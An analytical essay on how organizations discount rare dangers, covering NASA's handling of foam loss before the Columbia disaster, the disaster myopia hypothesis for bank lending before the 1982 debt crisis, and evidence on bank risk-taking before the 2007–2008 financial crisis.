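After the October 2002 flight, NASA's film analysts recommended that the agency declare the foam loss an anomaly, as it had with every earlier ramp loss it knew about. The review board, chaired by the shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, declined. It instead assigned the tank's managers an "action" to report on the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. Because an action was not an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's launch review, and the documents from that review do not mention it.

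At the review for the November flight, the tank's manager argued that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights and, falsely, that the design of the ramp had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the ramps. This estimate covered only the 61 flights since the last known loss, leaving out the three earlier losses, and it treated the left ramp as no more likely to shed foam than the right one, which had never been seen to shed any.

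The figure of 112 flights was also misleading, because a flight is evidence that the shuttle can survive losing a large piece of foam only if such a piece comes off. Before Columbia's last flight, this had happened on six known flights out of the 71 with adequate pictures, or about 8%. Someone who began with no idea whether the shuttle would survive such a loss would, after six survivals, estimate a 1/8 chance that the next one would cause a disaster (the mean of a Beta(1, 7) distribution). Multiplying this by the 8% rate of foam loss gives a risk of about 1% per flight. Using only the four losses NASA knew of at the time gives almost the same answer. An engineer with good reason to think foam harmless would have estimated a lower risk, but nobody had tested pieces of that size against the heat shield.

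NASA was also short of time. To regain the confidence of the White House and Congress, it had promised to bring the International Space Station to a stage called "core complete" by 19 February 2004. That required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The November flight also had to bring home a station crew before it exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the Board found that the evidence favoured the workforce. The Board was more cautious about the foam decision, saying only that the schedule appeared to have influenced it.

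### Three requests for pictures

On 17 January, the day after Columbia's launch, film analysts saw that debris had struck the shuttle. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera showed the point of impact clearly. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for military pictures of the wing in orbit.

Over the weekend a Boeing engineer estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will cut into a tile. Tests had checked Crater only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece measured about 1,200. The formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the small tests and did not allow for the tile's dense lower layer. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would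 penetrate the carbon panels. In one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers reasoned that foam would not get through because it was lighter than ice. So they were explaining away alarming results too, although they knew how uncertain their analysis was and wanted pictures to settle the question.

Two more requests followed on 21 January. A manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, called Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle integration. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, e-mailed his superior to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

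By the next morning Hale and Austin had contacted the military, which began to prepare. Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the group of managers in charge during the flight. She asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

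According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it" and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning the shuttle to expose its wing would interrupt the experiments on board. Managers argued that earlier pictures had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out. Nor had anyone tested the belief that nothing could be done, and the Board later worked out a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home.

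The engineers learned that they could get pictures only if there was a "mandatory need", a term most of them could not explain when the Board asked. They had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the pictures. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

On 23 January a flight director told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The next day Ham's team heard an oral summary of the damage analysis, without the engineers' charts. The speaker mentioned a lot of uncertainty but agreed when Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing. The minutes left out the exchange. By 26 January Rocha had also accepted the view that the damage did not threaten the flight, although most of the engineers still wanted pictures.

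Managers overrode the engineers less clearly than on the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching, whereas Columbia's engineers asked for evidence, did not get it and approved the conclusion anyway. Ham has said she did not know the damage team wanted pictures. That is possible, because Rocha had sent the request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. So the warning was reclassified and also partly unreported.

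### Why the Challenger reforms did not hold

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA's management practices "were as much a cause of the accident as the foam". It blamed years of tight budgets, schedule pressure, and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. It also found that NASA had relied on past success instead of testing, that organizational barriers had stifled dissent, and that an informal chain of command had developed outside the rules. Vaughan observes that all of this except the informal chain of command applied equally to Challenger.

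She argues that NASA had carried out many of the reforms that the Presidential Commission proposed in 1986, but that these mainly addressed individuals and procedures. The managers responsible for the launch moved to other posts or retired early. The agency built databases to track anomalies, let engineers take part in every level of launch review and brought astronauts into management. These changes did not address the budget and schedule pressures or the organizational layers that had hidden the seriousness of the O-ring problem from overseers.

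One important reform the Commission had asked for was a headquarters safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA set up the office, but the safety staff at each space centre still reported to that centre's director and were funded by the activities they were checking.

Other reforms decayed. NASA hired more safety staff after Challenger, then cut them when its budget fell and passed more of their work to contractors. Its trend analysis also deteriorated. The space station brought back schedule pressure, and each safe landing strengthened the belief that the shuttle was routine, which made the cuts look reasonable. According to Vaughan, the reforms also encouraged complacency. Many people at NASA thought the agency had changed so much that Columbia could have nothing in common with Challenger.

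Vaughan worked for the Board and wrote its chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. She acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the decay was ordinary forgetting, and that any accidents the reforms prevented are invisible in hindsight. The shuttle flew safely 87 times between the two disasters. Leo Tasca puts more weight on production pressure in a study summarized in Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests*. Tasca tested NASA's accidents against the theory that some failures are inevitable in complex systems, and classed Challenger and Columbia as preventable failures of single components, encouraged by deadlines and tight budgets.

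The Board's main structural remedy was an independent technical authority that would have the final say on engineering questions, get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA began designing a new safety centre before it had read the details, then found that the Board had meant something different. It kept the centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless, and started work on a separate authority. Such an authority could have given Rocha's team somewhere else to take its request. Before the flight, there were few objections about the foam for it to support, so it would have done less about that problem unless its own staff had raised it.

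### Could anyone have picked out foam beforehand?

Nearly all the anomalies found on returning shuttles proved harmless. Investigators who know which one destroyed Columbia can trace its history through the files and find a series of small concessions. They might find similar concessions if they searched the files on problems that never hurt anyone. If so, "normalization of deviance" may only describe ordinary learning that turned out badly.

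Vaughan concedes part of this. She writes that foam did not look like a danger signal at the time, and that worried engineers left no trail of memos about it as they had about the O-rings. She adds that NASA expected tile damage from the design stage and budgeted for repairs. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account, in which NASA first saw foam as a serious threat and only gradually came to see it as a maintenance issue. Both may be partly right, since NASA treated small tile damage as routine from the start but, until 2002, classed every large loss of ramp foam it knew of as an anomaly.

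Miller's *Ambiguous Threats* covers a workshop on Columbia by Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. Edmondson describes the foam strike as a threat that might or might not cause serious harm, and says people facing such threats naturally look for confirmation that all is well. That helps explain why managers were reassured, but several facts available before the launch should have set foam apart from other anomalies.

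NASA's definition of an "accepted risk" required that the agency fully understand a problem's cause and consider the problem unlikely to recur. Foam loss met neither condition, because nobody was sure why the foam came off, and years of drilling vent holes to release trapped gas had not stopped it. NASA was therefore wrong to classify foam loss as an accepted risk, regardless of what happened afterwards.

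The 1988 flight had also shown how dangerous debris could be. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander, Robert Gibson, told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. Mission control had the 1988 crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, but Columbia did not carry an arm in 2003.

In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. They found that about 15% of the tile area accounted for 85% of the risk. A hundred harmless strikes were therefore weak evidence that a large piece of debris would do no harm if it hit one of those areas.

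The strongest evidence against the hindsight objection is what managers said during the flight, before they knew how it would end. On 21 January Ham wrote to Dittemore that the October argument for flying "was lousy then and still is", although both had attended the review that accepted it. When she asked the next day whether foam was too light to ever cause dangerous damage, Austin replied "NO" and named the carbon panels among the critical areas.

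We cannot tell from these facts how many harmless problems would have looked just as alarming, because the Board's history of foam loss does not compare it with the shuttle's other accepted risks. If NASA had grounded the fleet for every problem of this kind, it might rarely have flown. The hindsight objection therefore partly defends the decision to keep flying in October 2002. It is a much weaker defence of refusing the pictures in January 2003, when taking them would have required little more than pausing the experiments.

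## Bank lending to developing countries before the 1982 debt crisis

In August 1982 Mexico told its foreign creditors that it could not keep up its debt payments, and Brazil, Argentina and other countries were soon in similar trouble. After the oil price rise of 1973, oil exporters had deposited much of their new income with large American and European banks, and the banks had lent it to countries that needed to borrow. By 1982 the loans were so large that a default by any one of several countries would have caused the banks severe losses.

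Unlike NASA's managers, who had damaged seals and tiles to explain before both shuttle accidents, bankers lending to developing countries had almost no warning incidents to explain. Countries had last defaulted in large numbers about forty years earlier. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) argued that long quiet periods like this one lead banks to take on more exposure than they can survive. The two economists had warned of a debt crisis two years before it came.

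### Risk, uncertainty and shocks

Their argument starts from the distinction that the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight drew between risk and uncertainty. Under pure risk, we know the probability of an event with complete confidence, as with the toss of a fair coin. Under pure uncertainty, we know nothing about its probability. Most events lie somewhere in between.

An event is closer to risk if it happens often compared with how often its causes change. A plain may flood only once in 25 years, but if the land and climate stay the same, several centuries of records give a good estimate of the probability. A financial crisis may be just as rare, but the economy changes so much between crises that the old record is a poor guide. Understanding the causes also helps to estimate the probability. Nobody needs a record of past tosses to know the odds for a fair coin, but economists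 understand economies far less well.

Guttentag and Herring define a shock as a very rare event with very large potential effects, such as default by a whole class of borrowers. The probability of a shock is therefore close to pure uncertainty. They call a bank's exposure "excessive" if the policies that allowed it rested on an underestimate of that probability.

They were mainly concerned with what they call a transfer shock, in which foreign borrowers become unable or unwilling to convert their own currency into the currency they owe. A Brazilian company could be profitable and still fail to repay a dollar loan if Brazil ran out of dollars. A single government's decisions could stop payments by every borrower in the country at once.

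Until 1982 a US national bank could generally lend no more than 10% of its capital to any one borrower. But regulators treated each borrower in a foreign country as separate if it had its own means of repayment in local currency and used the loan in its own business. A bank could therefore stay within the limit for every borrower and still have much of its capital at risk in one country.

In December 1982, nine of the largest US banks had claims on borrowers in Brazil equal to 48.8% of their capital and claims on borrowers in Mexico equal to 45.2%. Their combined capital was about $29 billion, so these claims came to roughly $27 billion. The percentages are averages, and some banks had lent more relative to their capital. Eight of the ten largest US banks reported loans to five troubled countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia) that together exceeded their equity, the part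 of capital that belongs to shareholders. At three of the banks, the loans were more than twice their equity.

### Why perceived risk falls in quiet times

When people cannot calculate a probability, they fall back on rules of thumb. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they remember examples. This works fairly well for common events but misleads for rare ones, because how easily people remember an event also depends on how long ago it happened.

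The other is the threshold heuristic, which spares managers' limited attention by letting them ignore a danger once it seems unlikely enough.

Together the two produce disaster myopia. As the last shock recedes, bankers find it harder to imagine another and judge it less likely. At some point their estimate of its probability drops below the threshold, and the possibility of a shock no longer affects their decisions. Banks then lend more and hold less capital against losses, so they grow more vulnerable the longer nothing goes wrong, even if nobody decides to take more risk.

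The evidence that Guttentag and Herring cite for these heuristics comes from outside banking. Tversky and Kahneman ran ten experiments with 1,500 people, and Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed 3,000 homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes about insurance. Large banks employ analysts and keep records, so they need not rely on memory as a homeowner might, but in the 1970s those records were poor. Banks routinely lent to countries without adequate figures on their existing debts, and figures on their reserves and trade arrived late.

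Most bankers who remembered the defaults of the 1930s had left the profession. Bankers who knew the history could argue that the world had changed, since governments had created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to help countries short of foreign currency. This was a fair reason to give less weight to the 1930s, but it should have left bankers more uncertain about the chance of default. They had no grounds for treating that chance as close to zero.

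### Earlier lending booms

Long periods with few defaults on foreign lending had ended in widespread default before. Only two of the roughly 800 foreign bond issues that US investors bought in the 1920s missed any payment before 1930. According to Guttentag and Herring, 84% of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were in some degree of default by 1937.

Their source for the 1920s was the economist Ilse Mintz, who called the decade "the defaultless era". Mintz (1951), in *The Default Index*, also measured how the quality of the loans changed while nobody was defaulting. For each group of government bonds, she calculated what share of the money had gone to borrowers who were in default at the end of 1937:

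| Lending cycle in which the bonds were issued | Share lent to borrowers in default at the end of 1937 |
|---|---|
| 1920–23 | 19% |
| 1923–27 | 34% |
| 1927–29 | 57% |

These shares are well below 84%, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of bonds. The later losses were very large on either measure, and Mintz's series also shows that lenders made their worst loans at the end of the boom. Early loans had more time to be repaid before the Depression, which could exaggerate the decline in loan quality, so Mintz counted a repaid loan as bad if the same borrower later defaulted.

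The quality of US domestic bonds also declined. Mintz cites George Edwards, who found that 18.6% of domestic bonds issued in 1920–22 and still outstanding were in default or close to it by December 1931, compared with 31.8% of those issued in 1927–28. Disaster myopia predicts this pattern, though Edwards blamed excessive competition among investment banks.

Guttentag and Herring trace the pattern back to the fourteenth century, when Edward III of England defaulted on a huge loan and ruined the three leading banks of Florence. In the next century the Medici bank forbade its branches to lend to rulers and wrote the ban into their founding agreements. It then made exceptions, and eventually lent heavily to Charles the Bold of Burgundy and Edward IV of England. Their defaults contributed to the bank's decline.

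Lending to rulers was tempting because they usually repaid small debts, often with money from new loans. But a good record was weak evidence that a ruler would repay a large debt, because the gain from defaulting grew with the debt. The same problem arises with countries, since each new loan changes the conditions under which the borrower next decides whether to repay.

### Pay, exit and rescue

In addition to psychology, Guttentag and Herring list several conditions that discouraged banks from finding out how likely a shock was. Some of these could lead to reckless lending even if bankers judged the probability correctly.

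Pay was one incentive to lend. Loan officers earned more and gained influence when lending grew, and most large US banks based bonuses on annual results, according to a consultant who advised them. A loan to a developing country added to profit at once, but a default might come a decade later, when the officer would probably have another job. Staff responsible for limiting exposure could not point to comparable profits. Banks set money aside for losses that were regular or already expected, and tax rules discouraged reserves against rare ones.

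Senior managers also believed they could get out in time. Banks kept their loans short, expecting to see trouble coming and let the loans run out without renewing them. Guttentag and Herring call this the policy of revocable commitments. Citibank explained in its 1981 annual report that shorter loans reduced country risk because they allowed the bank to adjust. One bank with better information might be able to get out by leaving the debt to others, but all the banks could not do so together, because a country that has spent the money cannot repay everyone at short notice. If several banks try to leave at once, they are likely to cause the crisis they wanted to avoid, and must then wait longer to be repaid.

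Banks also had reason not to worry because they expected governments to rescue them. A government might let one careless bank fail, but it could hardly let all the large banks fail together, so each bank was safer taking roughly the same risks as its competitors. Following the crowd also protected a banker's reputation. *Banking Disasters*, a later article by Herring on the same hypothesis, quotes Keynes's 1931 remark that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined "in a conventional way along with his fellows".

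Official encouragement may have strengthened this belief. In *Regulatory Aspects of the World Debt Problem* (1984), James Meigs, the chief economist of First Interstate Bank, sums up US officials' message in 1977 as telling banks to stay in because their country needed them, but to be careful. Meigs was defending the banks against new regulation, but he quotes the officials' public statements at length. The officials did want the banks to keep lending, since oil importers needed the money.

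Guttentag and Herring note that governments gave modest help after 1982, though this does not show what bankers had expected beforehand.

### Competition and the price of risk

Banks that took the danger seriously had difficulty acting on it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis in which lenders lose half of what a country owes them. To cover this risk, a bank must charge about one percentage point of extra interest, or $1 million a year on a $100 million loan. A rival that treats the probability as zero can leave out the extra charge and win the business. The chance that no crisis occurs for 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the rival will probably look like the better-run bank for two decades. In many markets, losses eventually drive out firms that misjudge their costs, but here the losses may come only after the careful firms have gone.

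Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 financial institutions a year entered the market for internationally syndicated loans for the first time. In a survey by the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and economists, 70% of the banks that replied rated aggressive pricing by newcomers as a very important pressure on lending margins.

Falling margins then gave banks a reason to hold less capital. If a bank earns $1 a year on every $100 of loans and holds $5 of capital against them, it returns 20% to shareholders. If competition cuts the profit to 80 cents, the bank can still return 20% by holding only $4 of capital. But it would then fail if it lost 4% of its loans, whereas before it could have survived a loss of nearly 5%. Once other banks have done the same, the lower level of capital becomes normal, and margins can fall again.

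Banks also lent where there was demand, even when this departed from their own plans. In early 1982, a large Japanese bank told Guttentag and Herring that its largest lending quotas were for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. But the countries it considered safest did not need to borrow much from it, and its largest actual exposures were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada.

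Interest rates are the nearest thing to a record of how risky the banks thought their loans were. A lender to a risky country charges a spread, which is extra interest above its own cost of borrowing. The economist Sebastian Edwards used spreads on loans to five Latin American countries to estimate the probability of default that lenders perceived from 1976 to 1980. That probability fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil, and rose significantly only for Venezuela. Guttentag and Herring thought the true probability of a major transfer shock was, if anything, rising in those years, because debts were growing and interest rates were becoming more volatile.

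Low spreads are consistent with disaster myopia but do not prove it, because banks can charge them for other reasons. In the example above, a bank that expects the government to cover half its losses needs a spread of only half a point. A bank that expects no help but thinks the annual chance of a crisis is 1% would charge the same. A bank that knows the full risk might also charge half a point to keep a customer.

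### The warnings before August 1982

Some people did warn of trouble. The Federal Reserve reported that Brazil and Mexico accounted for about half of US banks' lending to developing countries outside the oil exporters' group in December 1976. A few months later its chairman, Arthur Burns, told Congress that the Board was concerned about the banks' growing exposure, although their losses on foreign loans had been proportionally smaller than on domestic ones. Anthony Solomon, a senior Treasury official, was less worried, saying past losses did not suggest foreign lending endangered the banks. Officials also had a diplomatic reason for restraint. Henry Wallich, a Federal Reserve governor, pointed out that criticizing a bank's loans to a country could damage that country's credit.

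In May 1980 Guttentag and Herring told a conference that the probability of a credit shock appeared to have risen, because several debtor countries had become more vulnerable and a few large banks held a growing share of the debt. In June 1981 they argued in the *ABA Banking Journal*, a trade magazine, that a global debt crisis was looming. Jack Guenther, a senior vice president at Citibank, argued the opposite, reporting that between 1971 and 1980 Citibank had lost an average of 0.29% a year on its foreign loans and 0.70% on its domestic ones.

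Guenther's figures were probably accurate, but the two economists were worried about a rare event that would hit many borrowers together, and an average from ten years without such an event gives very little information about it. The warnings reached people who could act on them, but those people looked at past losses and reclassified the warnings as describing an acceptable risk.

Guttentag and Herring use cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information suggests that a past decision was unwise, to explain why so little changed. People can relieve this discomfort by ignoring the information, rejecting it, or changing their other beliefs so the decision still looks right. The larger a bank's loans to Mexico, the more its managers had to lose by admitting that the loans were a mistake. Cognitive dissonance explains why a bank does not reduce the exposure it built up through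 disaster myopia, even when new evidence suggests that it should.

Their main evidence is how banks lent in the last months. An IMF study found that every non-oil-exporting developing country that renegotiated its bank debt between 1978 and late 1983 had first borrowed very rapidly from banks. Much of the late lending was in new short-term loans, and some of it paid for capital flight, as residents who no longer trusted their government moved their savings abroad. The large banks should have noticed, because some of that money was being deposited with them.

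In the same essay, Guttentag and Herring offer another explanation, a "quicksand" effect in which a bank lends a troubled country more money so that it can keep paying interest on its old loans. A bank that could lose half its capital next month may prefer to risk a larger loss that might never come. Such a bank is not ignoring bad news. Robert Heller, an economist at Bank of America, wrote in a comment published with Meigs's paper that some of these countries might have been in difficulty in 1979 or 1980 if banks had lent less. He meant this as a defence of the banks, but it also suggests that the good repayment record of those years was partly a result of the lending. Bankers who took comfort from that record were relying on repayments partly funded by the banks' own loans.

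### Could the banks have foreseen it?

Meigs and Heller attributed the crisis to events outside the banks. Oil prices had risen sharply twice in a decade, and after the second rise the rich countries fought inflation with very high interest rates. This increased what the debtors owed just as a recession cut their exports. Meigs compared the bankers to a coach who picks a chess team and finds, halfway through the tournament, that the game has become ice hockey. The banks had tried to protect themselves by spreading their loans. Walter Wriston, the chairman of Citibank's parent company, said in 1978 that the bank did not know where trouble would come from, so it never had too much exposure anywhere.

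Both men worked for banks and opposed new regulation, but they were right that few people predicted the particular sequence of events. Even so, the banks had arranged most international loans at floating rates, which moved with market interest rates every three to six months. This protected the banks from a rise in rates by passing it on to the borrowers, and a large enough rise would strain all of them in the same quarter. Spreading loans across countries gave little protection against this risk. In Guttentag and Herring's terms, the contracts turned an interest-rate shock into a transfer shock. Bankers could have seen this without predicting when rates would rise.

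Supervisors also recognized the risk too late. US authorities began requiring banks to measure their exposure to each country and report large exposures to their directors, but only after the loans had become very large. In 1983 Congress told regulators to take country risk into account when setting minimum capital. According to Guttentag and Herring, regulators mostly applied the extra requirements to countries that were already in trouble, when banks no longer needed to be discouraged from lending to them.

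### A hypothesis that nobody can prove

Guttentag and Herring admit that they cannot demonstrate disaster myopia. To show that a bank's exposure was excessive, they would have to know the true probability of the shock, which nobody knows. A crisis does not reveal it, because an event with a 1% probability sometimes happens. Even if the exposure was excessive, the cause may have been bankers' pay or an expected rescue rather than disaster myopia.

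In December 1982 the nine banks had larger exposures to Japan (73.3% of capital) and the United Kingdom (55.2%) than to Brazil or Mexico. The Latin American loans seem reckless to us partly because we know which countries stopped paying.

In a footnote, Guttentag and Herring write that when shocks are very far apart, a Bayesian (someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability) would behave in the same way as someone using the availability heuristic. The Beta calculation used earlier for near misses shows why. Suppose a banker starts with Beta(1, 19), an expected 5% chance of a crisis each year. After 40 years without a crisis, this becomes Beta(1, 59), and the estimate falls by two-thirds to 1/60, or about 1.7%, even though the banker has made no mistake.

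The Bayesian estimate never reaches zero, however, whereas the threshold heuristic sets it to zero. A Bayesian should also give the quiet years less weight if borrowers now owe far more. A lower probability does not justify unlimited lending. With the estimate down by two-thirds, a bank could triple its loans without raising its expected loss, but a crisis that it would once have survived might now destroy it.

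The debt crisis had already happened, so Guttentag and Herring also applied their argument to a danger that had not yet produced a general crisis. Large US banks funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, much of it from foreign banks, and would be in trouble if their lenders suddenly stopped renewing it. They call this a funding shock. Continental Illinois had a warning in July 1982, when a small bank called Penn Square failed. Continental had bought many of Penn Square's bad loans, and it lost much of its US funding. It replaced the money with short-term loans from foreign banks. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy set off a run, and the foreign banks were among the first to withdraw their money. The authorities guaranteed all of Continental's creditors after nine days, but the run continued and the authorities had to take control of the bank.

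Other large banks had seen Continental's first run and the Latin American crisis, but the biggest cut their reliance on such borrowing by less than a tenth between 1981 and early 1984. Smaller banks, which depended on it much less, cut theirs by about a third. Guttentag and Herring expected no significant change until a major shock came, because no run had spread widely from bank to bank in the US since the 1930s. Economists have since tried to test for disaster myopia statistically in later crises.

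Herring's later example, the US savings and loan industry, fits the disaster myopia hypothesis less well than he suggests. These institutions made 30-year home loans at fixed rates and funded them with short-term deposits, so a rise in interest rates could ruin them. Rates jumped repeatedly from 1966, each time more severely, yet the institutions let their capital shrink throughout the 1970s. Their managers could hardly have forgotten a shock that kept recurring. Herring points out that the law confined the industry mainly to home loans, that its accounts did not show the falling value of those loans, and that deposit insurance removed the depositors' reason to worry. These conditions seem to explain more of the disaster than fading memory does.

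Since a direct test is impossible, Guttentag and Herring propose judging by symptoms, as doctors did for many diseases before anyone could identify the germ. A bank that does not know how much it has lent to each country has probably not thought about what would happen if one stopped paying. They also reject the excuse that no bank can prepare for every catastrophe, because a bank can decide how much to lend to Mexico even though it can do nothing about nuclear war.

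## Banks before the 2007–2008 financial crisis

In 2007 American house prices began to fall, and banks around the world lost money on securities backed by home loans. Many banks had bought these securities with short-term loans, which lenders stopped renewing. Lehman Brothers, a large US investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, and governments rescued many other banks.

Disaster myopia is easier to test in this crisis than in the debt crisis of 1982. Guttentag and Herring could not observe how likely bankers in the 1970s thought a default was, but before 2007 banks put their risk estimates into computer models. Bankers had also lived through a frightening crisis only nine years earlier, and researchers have since examined what they did with their own money.

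### Risk models fitted to a calm decade

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. (The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average.) In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, Haldane (2009) pointed out that if daily losses followed the normal bell curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would occur about once in the age of the universe. He concluded that this model was wrong.

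Banks measured much of their risk by "value at risk", an estimate of how much they could lose on a fairly bad day. They fed these models huge amounts of data, but it described an unusually calm period. Haldane calls the years from 1998 to 2007 the "golden decade" and compares them with British records going back to 1857:

| UK measure | Standard deviation, 1998–2007 | Standard deviation, long run |
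|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Earnings growth | 0.5 | 6.4 |

The UK regulator required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year recession. As of 2007, the worst fall in output in the previous 25 years was 1.4%, but the average one-in-25-year fall over the whole record was 3.8%. A 3.8% fall is about 11 standard deviations below average growth in the golden decade's figures, which makes it look impossible, but only about two below in the long-run figures.

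The same error made insurance against disaster far too cheap. Haldane calculated that someone who used the golden decade to price insurance against a fall in British shares would have charged about 45% too little for ordinary cover and nearly 90% too little for cover that paid out only after shares had halved. The American insurer AIG had sold protection of this kind on debt, and by early 2009 it had lost more than $60 billion on it before offsets. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of AIG's financial products business had told investors it was hard to see any reasonable scenario in which the company would lose even one dollar on its mortgage deals (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*).

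These figures show how badly a calm sample can mislead, but not why banks relied on it. Haldane blames disaster myopia and two other failures. One is that banks looked at their own risks in isolation, although trouble at one bank spreads to others. When he estimated British banks' risks assuming other banks were also in trouble, the typical figure rose by about 40%.

The other failure was in incentives. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the regulator held seminars on stress tests, in which a bank calculates what a severe shock would do to it. The officials asked why banks were testing only very mild shocks. According to Haldane, the other bankers stared at their shoes when one answered that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe test. The banker said that in a shock that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would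 have to rescue the bank anyway.

This is one official's recollection of one remark, but it describes how a warning can fail regardless of how likely anyone thinks the event is. Managers never received the warning because nobody ran the test that would have produced it. Haldane's later experience supports the banker's remark. When the authorities asked banks to work through a scenario like the crisis then under way, some replied that it would take months. He concluded that banks had been using stress tests to satisfy regulators rather than to manage risk.

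### A statistical test of disaster myopia

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, tried to test the disaster myopia hypothesis directly. They examined data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009 for risk-taking that rose during the quiet years and fell after the shock. They measured risk-taking as a bank's liquid assets (cash and things it can quickly sell) divided by its liabilities other than short-term funding. They took a high ratio as a sign that a bank saw little danger and had let the time spans of its assets and its funding diverge.

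Cornand and Gimet found that a bank's ratio in one year strongly predicted its ratio in the next. Each extra point was associated with a ratio 0.58 to 0.82 points higher a year later, depending on which other factors they took into account. Ratios in 2007 were positively associated with those in 2005 and 2006. Ratios in 2009 were positively associated with those in 2008 but, in most versions of the analysis, negatively associated with those in 2006, which they interpret as a break caused by the crisis. They conclude that the banks showed disaster myopia.

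The evidence does not support so firm a conclusion. The ratio is a poor measure of risk, because a bank can raise it by becoming safer. Suppose a bank has $40 of longer-term liabilities and $20 of liquid assets, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If it doubles its liquid assets to protect itself against a run, its ratio rises to 1.0 and it appears to be taking twice the risk. Cornand and Gimet note that other researchers treat a large share of cash as a sign of caution. Missing data also reduced the sample. Eight years of data on 7,360 banks would give nearly 59,000 observations, but the main estimates use only between 931 and 8,540.

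The test's main weakness is that it does not measure what bankers believed. Risk-taking would persist from year to year if bankers had forgotten the last crisis, but also if they were chasing bonuses, counting on a rescue or running the same business as before. The finding that comes closest to supporting disaster myopia is that banks took more risk when stock markets were calm. This relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four versions of the test that included it, and it was reversed in another.

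### The 1998 crisis as a warning

Haldane observes that the last three systemic crises, in 1987, 1998 and 2007, came about a decade apart, and suggests that risk managers may remember a crisis for ten years at most. The gap before the 1982 debt crisis was much longer, at forty years, and many bankers of 1998 were still working in 2007.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors who had speculated with borrowed money had to sell other assets to cover their losses, and prices fell around the world. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had almost never had a losing month, lost 44% of its capital in August. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that its collapse would harm other firms and arranged for 14 of them to put in about $3.6 billion. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost about half their market value in two months. Robert Rubin, the US Treasury Secretary,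 called the turmoil the worst financial crisis in fifty years.

This was a near miss for the banks. They could attribute their survival to luck or to a sound system, and their shares rose by an average of 18% in the six months after their lowest point.

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, tested whether banks had learned from the 1998 crisis. They compared how far the shares of 347 US banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006 fell in 1998 and in the 2007–2008 crisis. The banks hit hardest in 1998 should have done better than others the second time if they had learned from the first crisis, and worse again if they had kept the same business model.

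Banks whose shares lost more value in 1998 also lost more in the 2007–2008 crisis. Each percentage point lost in 1998 was associated with a further loss of 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, leverage (how much a bank relies on borrowed money) and other characteristics, a bank whose 1998 loss was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse lost 6.1 points a year more in the later crisis, when the average loss was 31% a year. Such a bank was also 5 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 7.5%.

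The banks hit hardest in 1998 account for most of the link between banks' performance in the two crises. In 2007–2008, the worst fifth from 1998 did about 17 percentage points a year worse than the best fifth, while the groups in between did not differ clearly from the best. Fifty-one banks were in the bottom third in both crises, compared with the roughly 39 we would expect if performance in the two had been unrelated.

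Fahlenbrach and colleagues also checked whether the same banks' shares perform poorly at all times. Bank stock returns in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm period from mid-2005 to the end of 2006, and returns over a similar stretch of 1997 did not predict returns in the later crisis. The banks therefore seem to have had a weakness that showed only under stress.

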